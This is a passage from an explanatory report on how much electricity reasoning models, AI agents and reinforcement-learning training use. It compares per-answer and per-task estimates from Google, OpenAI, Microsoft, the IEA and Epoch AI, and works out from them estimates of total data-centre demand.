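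Ratios this large also imply that the answers without reasoning were very short. Energy per token barely changes, so a 150-fold gap in energy implies a very roughly 150-fold gap in length. If R1 wrote 5,000 tokens per answer with reasoning, it wrote only about 33 without it, or a sentence or two. The test used a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. An earlier round of the project measured 1.72 Wh per answer for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, without reasoning. R1's 7.6 Wh is only 4.4 times that figure, though the settings may have changed between rounds.

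*Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) gives an extreme case of a short baseline. (Kao is also one of Wiesner's co-authors.) The test used a model with one billion parameters and multiple-choice questions that it could answer with a single token, A, B, C or D. Prompting the model to reason step by step, in up to 512 tokens, multiplied its energy use by 120 to 150. Reasoning improved its accuracy, especially in maths, but a model eight times larger did better still on the same questions without reasoning, and used only 35–65% more energy than the small model's one-token answers.

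*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) draws on 134 published estimates to set reference values of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, a ratio of 14. This agrees well with the Microsoft simulation, but it is weaker support than it looks because nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one study that modelled energy use without measuring it. The ten estimates range from 1.1 to 34 Wh.

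### Why the published figures disagree

Estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer used to differ by a factor of ten or more. In 2023, Alex de Vries-Gao estimated about 3 Wh for ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method. The same year, Google measured its own servers in daily use and reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini app. Bahi found that five estimates for typical production chat systems, including Altman's and Google's, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

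Oviedo and colleagues say that figures from small or unoptimised set-ups overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The range comes from comparing three earlier figures, adjusted to the same number format, with their own simulation:

- The IEA's 2025 estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was 2.25 Wh, against 0.63 Wh in the simulation, a ratio of 3.6.
- The AI Energy Score's measurement of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.01 Wh, against 0.09 Wh, a ratio of 11.
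- The IEA's 2025 estimate for Mixtral 8x22B, a French open model, was 1.25 Wh, against 0.06 Wh, a ratio of 21.

All the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and comparing other people's figures with their own model is not an independent test. Luo and colleagues, at a university in Guangzhou, ran an independent test. Using the same model on the same server, they measured 29.8 joules per token when it solved maths problems one at a time and 0.92 joules per token when it was fully loaded with chat requests, a 32-fold difference. At the fully loaded rate, the AIME answer that used 87 Wh would have used 2.7 Wh, or a little more because a long answer leaves room for fewer other users.

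The busy-server figures are therefore the better estimates for large commercial services. A company that runs a model on its own half-idle machine will use an amount of energy closer to the figures that Oviedo and colleagues call overestimates. Even the largest services are not fully loaded all day, and idle machines accounted for 10% of the energy per prompt in Google's measurement.

Counting only the accelerators underestimates the electricity used. Google's 0.24 Wh includes processors, memory, idle machines, cooling and power conversion. Google got 0.10 Wh when it counted only the active accelerators. Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings missed 41–45% of the electricity their server drew, even without counting the building's cooling.

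To make estimates comparable, Bahi multiplies accelerator-only figures by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to the accelerators' share of it. This raises Google's accelerator-only estimate from 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh, still below its full figure of 0.24 Wh, because Google took the narrower estimate from unusually busy machines in its most efficient data centres. Only one of the 132 energy estimates in the database fully counts idle machines.

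*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This estimate is broader still because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Reasoning also widens the gap between the median and mean energy used per prompt. Google's median is unusual. According to the method quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Prompts that go to more energy-intensive models don't affect that figure as long as they remain a minority.

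In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the median ordinary query uses 0.31 Wh. The average is 0.73 Wh, because some answers are much longer than others and because the average includes an allowance for quiet hours, spare machines and networks. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the average rises to 1.7 Wh, and the long reasoning queries use about 60% of the energy. A company could therefore report nearly the same median while its average electricity use per query more than doubled.

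The main figures for a single answer, with the conditions behind them, are:

| Answer | Energy per answer | Conditions | Equipment counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Commercial service | Whole data centre |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary query | 0.31 Wh (median) | Simulated busy server | Server and building |
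| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.72 Wh (mean) | No batching | GPUs |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | 3.91 Wh (median) | Simulated busy server | Server and building |
| ML.ENERGY, DeepSeek-R1 | 7.45 Wh (median) | Test with batching, newer chips | GPUs |
| AI Energy Score, 70-billion-parameter R1 | 7.6 Wh (mean) | Standardised test | GPUs |
| Luo and colleagues, AIME problem | 87 Wh (mean) | One request at a time | Whole server |

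### Agents

An agent calls the model many times, so it can use far more energy per task than a single reasoning answer does. The IEA's 2026 report compares the two using the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. A plain answer takes 0.05 Wh, and an answer with reasoning takes 7.6 Wh. An agent takes 1.14 Wh per task without reasoning and 50 Wh with it, a thousand times as much as a plain answer.

The IEA calculated the 50 Wh figure by scaling up the AI Energy Score results for single answers to the number of tokens in a task with four to six model calls. It describes the result as an order of magnitude. The figure is higher than it would otherwise be because the single-answer tests did not reproduce an optimised commercial service, and lower because it counts only the GPUs and assumes few calls. It is about 200 times Google's 0.24 Wh, if that is used as the baseline instead of the very short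 plain answer.

Two 2026 studies measured the energy agents used when trying to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified collection, and their results were almost 300 times apart. Luo and colleagues' agent used an average of 830 Wh per task over 50 tasks, which is about 35 minutes of running time at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. *AgentStop*, a study by Pham and colleagues of agents on consumer devices, found that a failed bug fix used about 3 Wh. Runs could take 50–60 model calls and up to ten minutes. The agents' model activates only a small part of its network for each token, and it ran on an Apple computer that draws a small fraction of a server's power. In the same study, a failed attempt at a web-research question used 0.35 Wh.

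The 830 Wh is high mostly because the agent had the server to itself. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token written as the same server uses under full load. The maths test, which also ran one request at a time, used 32 times as much, so working as an agent only doubled the energy per token. Part of that doubling came from time spent running commands and tests, when the GPUs dropped from about 800 watts to 150 but the rest of the server kept drawing power. If the same doubling applied on a fully shared server, the task would have used about 26 Wh.

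The rest of the factor of two came from reading. Each time an agent takes a step, such as opening a file or running a test, it sends the model the whole history of the task again. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. Servers can reuse earlier results stored in the key-value cache, which takes much less energy than processing the text again but still uses some.

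Reading becomes the main use of energy for heavy users of coding agents. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own records from Anthropic's Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.9 million per prompt. The model wrote 0.4% of the tokens and re-read 96% from the cache. He estimated 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and 600 Wh for his median session.

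Simon Couch, a software developer, had done a similar calculation in January 2026 and got 41 Wh for his median session. Hausfather's estimate is 15 times higher almost entirely because his sessions used more tokens, around ten million each compared with about 590,000 for Couch. Both estimates come to 60–70 Wh per million tokens.

That agreement is not independent confirmation, because neither of them measured any electricity. Both had exact token counts and had to assume the energy per token. Couch started from an Epoch AI estimate that a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 40 Wh to answer. He then split the energy between kinds of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which gave:

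- 1,950 Wh per million tokens written
- 390 Wh per million tokens of new input, or 490 Wh if the server also stores them in the cache
- 39 Wh per million tokens re-read from the cache

At these rates, Hausfather's average prompt takes roughly 110 Wh for re-reading, 50 Wh for taking in new material and 20 Wh for writing. A formula that counts only the tokens written would therefore miss most of an agent's energy use, which is why Oviedo and colleagues exclude long histories and tool use from their study. The energy needed to re-read a token is the least certain number here, since no company publishes it. Hausfather let it vary from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read a new token, and that accounts for much of the range of his estimates.

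Several agents working together usually use even more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared arrangements of agents on software tasks and found that energy use generally rose with their complexity, with a few exceptions in tasks such as log analysis.

### Energy per correct answer

Comparing energy per answer treats a wrong answer as equal to a right one. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes a different measure:

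energy per completed task = energy of all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts

If an agent uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, it uses an average of 200 Wh per completed task. Longer reasoning raises this figure if the model still fails, but can lower it if the model gets many more answers right.

The energy gap is smaller per correct answer when the reasoning model is right more often. On AIME, OpenAI reported scores of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem. If the two models' answers used Oviedo and colleagues' median energy for ordinary and long queries, GPT-4o would use 2.6 Wh per correct answer and o1 5.3 Wh, although real answers to such hard problems would be longer. o1 would then use about twice as much energy per correct answer, compared with 13 times as much per answer. On easy questions that both models always get right, the gap would stay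 at 13 times.

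## How much electricity do reasoning models and agents use in total?

Chatbot answers, including long reasoning ones, probably account for at most a few per cent of data centres' electricity. Agents make the total much harder to estimate. All the language-model work that outsiders can count, including agents, uses somewhere between 10 and 90 TWh a year, compared with the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. The companies that have the figures to narrow this range have not published them.

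### Counting tasks

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of tasks by the electricity each one uses. Ten billion tasks a day is a useful round number because it roughly matches the number of web searches made worldwide each day. It is also four times the 2.5 billion queries a day that ChatGPT handled in July 2025. That is 3.65 trillion tasks a year at ten billion a day.

| Task | Electricity per task | Total per year | Share of all data centres (485 TWh) | Share of AI-focused data centres (about 150 TWh) |
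|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat answer | 0.3 Wh | 1.1 TWh | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Long reasoning answer | 4 Wh | 15 TWh | 3% | 10% |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | 183 TWh | 38% | 122% |

The IEA's projection for 2030 implies the 150 TWh for AI-focused data centres.

The bottom row can't describe 2025 because it exceeds all the electricity those data centres used that year. 150 TWh a year would cover about 8 billion agent tasks a day at 50 Wh each, or about one for every person alive. It would cover fewer than 3 billion coding prompts a day like those Hausfather recorded, at 150 Wh each.

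The bottom row is also the least certain. Estimates for an ordinary answer on a busy server now agree to within a factor of two, but the two studies of agents fixing software bugs found 3 Wh and 830 Wh. An error that large in the agent figure matters far more than the remaining uncertainty about chat, because chat uses so little electricity. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would use about 0.3 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of data centres' electricity.

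### Microsoft's estimate for a billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation. They drew queries at random from their simulation, added up the energy, and multiplied the total by 1.31 to allow for quiet hours, spare machines and networks. One billion ordinary queries a day used 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a billion Wh) a day. When a tenth of the queries were long reasoning ones, the total rose to 1.7 GWh. Modest improvements in models, software and chips, which together cut energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 3, reduced that total to 0.8 GWh.

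Serving a billion queries a day, with reasoning included, would use 1.7 GWh a day, or 0.6 TWh a year, which is a small amount. A 30-megawatt data centre full of H100 chips, running at 80% of capacity, uses just under 0.6 GWh a day, so three of them could serve all of these queries.

The researchers also estimate that ten billion ordinary queries a day would use about 1.2 TWh a year with the efficiency improvements. Without the improvements the total would be 2.7 TWh, and if a tenth of the queries were long it would be 6.2 TWh, or 1.3% of data centres' electricity.

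The total depends heavily on the assumption that one query in ten is long. The two totals imply that a long query uses about 10 Wh on average, overheads included, compared with 0.7 Wh for an ordinary one. The median for long queries is 3.91 Wh. If half of the ten billion daily queries were long, the total would be 20 TWh a year. If all of them were, it would be 38 TWh, still only a quarter of the electricity used in AI-focused data centres.

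Oviedo and colleagues chose a tenth as the share of long queries because long queries then account for roughly half of all tokens. This matches data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. The OpenRouter data cover 100 trillion tokens, but developers who use the service probably use reasoning more heavily than the general public. The share of reasoning in ChatGPT or Gemini could be higher or lower than a tenth.

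These totals leave out agents. The researchers acknowledge that tool calls, or many model calls running in parallel, could dominate an agent's energy use.

### The electricity that chat doesn't explain

The IEA made a similar estimate. Assuming ten billion queries a day at a generous average of 1 Wh each, to allow for some reasoning and image work, it got 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' electricity. That is a steady draw of about 0.4 gigawatts, while each of the leading AI companies is trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new capacity. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for something else, such as training, video, agents or business systems that don't appear in public usage figures. None of the companies that disclosed their energy per query has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

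The gap is large partly because most of the 485 TWh powers websites, storage, company databases and other services unrelated to language models. But the IEA's 3.6 TWh is still only 2.4% of the roughly 150 TWh used by AI-focused data centres.

The number of AI chips gives a rough check on the 150 TWh. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold by then need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running at full power all year, they would use about 88 TWh. Cooling, processors, memory and other servers in the same buildings would raise that figure, while time spent below full power would lower it. The two figures are therefore compatible, and other uses must account for somewhere around 100 TWh or more of AI electricity.

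### Counting tokens

Tokens are a better measure of volume than queries, because a query can be a one-line question or a request to read a whole code base. Google publishes the most data on token use. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave monthly totals of 9.7 trillion tokens two years earlier, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.) Annual growth therefore slowed from about fiftyfold to about sevenfold. Google's *Q3 earnings call* remarks put the October 2025 total at over 1.3 quadrillion, so growth from then to May 2026 was at an annual rate of less than fivefold.

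More recent numbers, compiled by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, cover only Google's API, which other companies use to build Google's models into their own software. API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly 32 billion in the third, 4.6 times as much as a year earlier. The number of Gemini app users grew by only 54% over the same twelve months.

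OpenAI and Microsoft have published less. The figure for OpenAI is the count of ChatGPT queries from 2025. The investor Tunguz cites more than 250 Microsoft customers on course to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that use of the agent features on GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, has more than doubled, measured in the credits customers pay with. Neither Microsoft figure is a company total.

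Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that AI models worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. An ordinary query in the Microsoft simulation has 500 tokens of input and a few hundred of output. Ten billion such queries a day would use less than 10 trillion tokens, about 2% of the total. Short questions therefore account for a small share of the world's tokens, only slightly larger than their share of its AI electricity.

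Most of the traffic must come from requests with much longer inputs. The average request on OpenRouter contains about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, and coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input. If the average request worldwide were the same size as OpenRouter's, 440 trillion tokens would mean about 65 billion requests a day, far more than people are likely to type. Software makes many of them, for instance when a search engine has a model summarise the pages it found, or when an agent takes another step.

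### From tokens to electricity

Converting tokens to electricity is hard because, at Couch's rates for coding agents, a written token takes fifty times as much energy as one re-read from the cache. The annual total of 160 quadrillion tokens gives very different results depending on the mix:

| Assumption about the world's tokens | Average per million tokens | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all re-read from the cache, as in Couch's and Hausfather's coding sessions | 60–70 Wh | about 10 TWh |
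| One in nine written, at the Microsoft formula's rate, with no energy for reading | about 110 Wh | about 18 TWh |
| One in nine written and nothing cached, at Couch's rates | about 560 Wh | about 90 TWh |

The top of the range is probably too high. On these figures, Google handles about a quarter of the world's tokens. At 560 Wh per million tokens, its language models would use about 22 TWh a year, nearly half of the electricity the company used in 2025, and Google also has to power Search, YouTube and its cloud business. Couch's rates are also for a large, expensive model, whereas Google probably answers many search queries with small ones.

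Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It imagined every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The calculation is based on how arithmetic speed limits a server when it reads a prompt and memory speed limits it when it writes a response. A well-run server does both kinds of work at the same time, so a batch of requests takes as long as whichever kind takes longer in total. Epoch AI then adjusted its formula to fit 111 benchmark runs, which indicated that real servers reach about 65% of their chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

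The chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million if the input were 128,000 tokens. The world's traffic is about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If the ratio of input to output were 8 to 1, about 560 million of those tokens would be output, less than 3% of the chips' capacity. At 128 to 1, about 39 million would be output, or 8% of the lower capacity.

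That suggests a figure at the low end of the range in the table, or below it. But the calculation assumes that servers are always full, and Epoch AI thinks leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. Real use would therefore take a bigger share of the chips, perhaps several times bigger, but would still leave most of them free for other work.

If long reasoning queries produce about half of all written tokens, as the OpenRouter data suggest, the middle row of the table implies that reasoning uses about 9 TWh a year, or 2% of data centres' electricity. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate for reasoning models, but it depends on a share measured on one service.

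### What else could be using the electricity

Coding agents are the best-documented heavy use. Epoch AI estimated that about 14 million developers use AI daily, based on an estimate of 30 million software engineers worldwide and a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million each per day. At 60–70 Wh per million tokens, that is about 1.5 kWh a day per person, roughly what a refrigerator uses. If all 14 million developers used that much, their agents would consume about 8 TWh a year. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and if all 14 million did that, the total would be about 44 TWh a year.

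Those totals are for a hypothetical case in which every developer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as employees of the richest technology companies do. They amount to 5–30% of the electricity used in AI-focused data centres, so coding agents could become a large part of the total, but not most of it. Use is growing very fast where budgets allow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

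**Images and video** take far more energy per request than text. The IEA estimates about ten times as much for a high-resolution image and hundreds to thousands of times as much for a video. The volumes known so far are too small to close the gap. By May 2026 people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana model, which took 0.15 TWh at 3 Wh each. Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos since 2023. If one in ten were a video that took 300 Wh, the videos would have used 3 TWh over three years. Other companies' video use is unknown. About 90 million videos a day at 300 Wh each would use 10 TWh a year.

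**Business use** appears partly in the token counts, which include traffic through APIs. More than 375 of Google's cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026. But the counts leave out AI that doesn't produce text. The IEA mentions recommendation engines, which choose the videos, posts or products a site displays and can also run on accelerators. Epoch AI also finds that organisations other than the top labs hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. Business use may be large, and it is the hardest category to measure from outside.

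**Training and research** could take much of the rest, but sources disagree about training's share. The IEA says the balance of AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively" from training to inference, but it gives no percentages. Oviedo and colleagues consider training a greater strain on power grids than inference. If the IEA is right, inference must include a lot besides chat, because chat answers use so little electricity. If training still takes half or more of the electricity, much less is left to explain.

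The shortage of computing in 2026 is hard to explain by token counts alone. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy hours and rewarded them for working at quiet ones, which it would have no reason to do if its chips were mostly idle. Anthropic's models are probably larger than the one in Epoch AI's calculation, its customers' requests are longer, and it also needs chips for research.

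### Agents that nobody is watching

Human attention limits how much people use a chatbot, because somebody has to type each question, wait for the answer and read it. The IEA points out that agents can keep running when no user is waiting, so their demand for computing doesn't have to depend on human attention.

This separation already seems well under way in some companies, judging by their token counts. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's figure works out to about a million written tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 tokens of input for each token of output. Someone who read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours would get through about 320,000 tokens. The employees can't have read most of what the models wrote, and they didn't need to, since much of it would have been intermediate steps, code and tests.

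Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion in May. The number of engineers can't have grown sixfold in two months, so each must have been giving the tools far more work. At the coding-agent rate of energy use per token, 3 trillion tokens a day still comes to only about 0.07 TWh a year.

Consumer products now work the same way. At its May 2026 event, Google introduced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs day and night on virtual machines in Google's cloud, and "information agents" that keep searching for whatever a user has asked about. Their electricity use will depend mostly on settings that Google chooses. If 100 million people each had an agent that checked for news once an hour, the agents would run 2.4 billion times a day. At the IEA's figure of 1.14 Wh for an agent task without reasoning, they would use 1 TWh a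 year, and at 50 Wh with reasoning they would use 44 TWh, even though the number of users and their screen time would be the same.

When human attention no longer limits use, money and the supply of chips still do. Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. Operators can also delay unattended work and run it at night on servers that would otherwise be half empty. Fuller servers use less energy per token, but total electricity use goes up.

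In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures measure how much work the chips could do, so they aren't direct evidence of how much agent work they did. Electricity use also doesn't grow at the same rate as capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while the IEA estimates that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The rates differ partly because newer chips do more work per watt, and partly because of timing, since chips installed in December used almost no electricity that year.

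In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing around tenfold a year and expected it to outrun supply, which was growing 3.4-fold. Google's more recent API figures show 4.6-fold growth, which suggests a narrower gap. If demand does outrun supply, the number of chips will determine how much electricity AI uses, and extra demand will lead to higher prices, tighter quotas and a shift to smaller models.

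### What the companies would have to publish

Even an exact token count leaves electricity use uncertain, mostly because the mix of tokens and models is unknown. Google's token totals very likely combine input and output, and they don't separate large models from small ones or new text from text re-read from the cache.

No company has published the number of agent tasks it runs or the average energy per task. The share of reasoning in the main chatbots is also unknown, as is the electricity used by recommendation systems, video and experiments. Estimates that add up individual uses therefore cover only a fraction of the total, and estimates that start from chips or buildings don't show what the machines were used for.

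The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose more systematically, including how they expect to divide future capacity between kinds of work and how energy per query will change as reasoning and agents become normal. Electricity totals by type of work would be more useful than another figure for a typical prompt. Google's 0.24 Wh is for the median text prompt in the Gemini app, while its 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month cover all its products, so multiplying the two would not give its total electricity use.

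## How much does training reasoning models add?

Training a single leading AI model probably uses less than 0.5 TWh, about a thousandth of the electricity data centres used in 2025. The research behind all the models uses far more, perhaps 25–50 TWh a year, or 5–10% of the data-centre total. Reasoning accounts for a growing share of that research energy, but outsiders can only guess how large.

### How a model learns to reason

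A developer first pretrains a model by having it predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. Reasoning models are produced by a later stage called reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

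Suppose the model tries a maths question 16 times. Four attempts reach the right answer and score 1, the other twelve score 0, and the average is 0.25. One common form of the adjustment is:

change in parameters ∝ sum over attempts of (score − average score) × (direction that makes that attempt more likely)

If four of 16 attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the model moves towards whatever the four successful chains of thought did differently. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore have to keep finding problems that the model solves only some of the time.

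Early versions of the method relied on human judgements of the model's answers. For reasoning, developers increasingly use automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid, or have a second model judge the answers. Wiesner and colleagues consider this change very important because people no longer have to do the judging.

### Why reinforcement learning resembles inference

In pretraining the text already exists, so the accelerators can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, as they do with a user's prompt. In reinforcement learning the model must first write each attempt, one token at a time. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 16 attempts at one question total 160,000 tokens.

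Couch's rates for coding agents give a rough idea of how much more energy reinforcement learning uses per token than pretraining. He put writing at 1,950 Wh per million tokens and reading new text at 390 Wh. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the software has to work backwards through the network to find which parameters to change. Pretraining on a million tokens would then take about 1,170 Wh. Reinforcement learning, in which the model also writes the tokens, would take 1,950 + 1,170 = 3,120 Wh, more than 60% of it for writing. The true gap is probably smaller, since the developer can keep the servers full when no user is waiting.

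At that rate, a million problems with 16 attempts each would take 0.5 GWh. Going through the whole set a hundred times would take 50 GWh.

Reinforcement learning is not limited by the amount of human text, as pretraining is. Wiesner and colleagues quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said of pretraining that "there's only one internet". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text and can produce something new each time it retries a problem after an adjustment. It still needs hard problems with reliable scoring. These are easy to arrange in maths and programming but much harder for, say, legal advice.

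### From megawatts to gigawatt-hours

The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a rare disclosure about the size of training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. A run of exactly that size on H100 chips would work out like this:

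- An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training achieves a third of that, the run takes 83 million chip-hours, or about 39,000 chips for 90 days.
- A busy eight-chip server draws 7.1 kW, or 0.89 kW per chip. With a PUE of 1.2 that becomes 1.07 kW, so the whole run draws about 41 megawatts.
- 41 MW × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 89,000 MWh, or 89 GWh.

That is about as much electricity as ChatGPT would use in three and a half months to answer 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh each. Newer chips would need less.

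Some runs are probably larger. Wiesner and colleagues describe Colossus, the xAI data centre that had 200,000 GPUs in 2025. If those GPUs drew as much power as H100s, a 90-day run on all of them would draw about 213 MW and use 460 GWh.

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the computing used for leading training runs has been growing four to five times a year, though he has little data on closed models after early 2025. Electricity use grows more slowly because each watt delivers more computing over time. OpenAI's data-centre capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year, while its computing power quadrupled, so each watt delivered about a third more computing every year. If training runs gained efficiency at the same rate, their energy use would have grown three to nearly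 four times a year.

McCandlish's figure is a reason not to project that trend forward. He was correcting people who overestimate how much computing Anthropic's models take, and he included the models that had advanced the state of the art.

Grid operators care about peak power as well as total energy use. The IEA says that AI work, unlike ordinary data-centre work, makes power draw swing widely and quickly, which is why it expects data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Reinforcement learning may be easier for grids to accommodate than pretraining, because the model's attempts at problems don't depend on one another and several buildings can share the work of generating them.

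### Reinforcement learning's share

When European officials were drafting the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the computing used to train a model, and everything else, including reinforcement learning, took the rest, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI now says that later stages can take significant computing, but doesn't give a percentage. For xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, reinforcement learning probably used nearly as much computing as pretraining.

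OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The scores don't show how much electricity the extra training used.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning sustained long, log-linear improvement. In a log-linear pattern, each tenfold increase in training brings about the same gain as the last. This supports Wiesner and colleagues' claim that more computing keeps paying off, but it also means that every step costs ten times as much as the one before. The cost is easy to miss while reinforcement learning is small:

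| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | +9% |
| 10% | 1.10 | +82% |
| 100% | 2.00 | +450% |

A developer could therefore scale up reinforcement learning a hundredfold, from 1% to 100% of pretraining, and only double the total computing used for training. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Models probably improved unusually fast in 2024 and 2025 partly because reinforcement learning was still small compared with pretraining, so developers could scale it up without adding much to the total. Once the two stages are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as a company's total computing supply.

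### Experiments and final runs

A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

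The 83 million chip-hours in the example above would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour, the price implied by OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 and You's estimates of its capacity. Even if research took only $4.5 billion, just over half of Anthropic's bill, a run of that size would be less than 4% of the research spending. Ten such runs in six months would leave more than 60% for other work, such as experiments, abandoned runs and generating training data. The estimate assumes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning.

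Experiments are also getting bigger. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the computing required doubled every year.

AI itself gives companies a reason to spend more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

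software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI tools quadruple the work researchers get done but compute stays the same, progress speeds up only 2.1-fold, because researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas. If compute also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. Anthropic's spending on compute for research and customers combined reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

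### Training against inference

Anthropic's bill seems to contradict the IEA's statement that AI's energy use has shifted decisively to inference. The IEA gives no percentages for that shift. Its figures on users and revenue show inference growing quickly, but they don't measure the electricity used by training or inference.

Both can be right, because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. You estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five divided their compute as Anthropic did in 2026, with two thirds for research, their research would take at most about a third of the world total. Inference would still use more compute unless everybody else spent more than a third of their chips on training. That seems unlikely, since many of those chips run recommendation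 systems and cloud services.

AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, and a third of that is 50 TWh. An estimate based on OpenAI's capacity is lower. That capacity averaged about 1.1 gigawatts over 2025, or 10 TWh if it ran at full load all year, and You estimates that the company has 10–15% of the world's AI compute. On that basis, the five developers would have used about 40 TWh, including about 25 TWh for research. The ratio of research to inference is the weakest part of both estimates, because it comes from one company in a later year.

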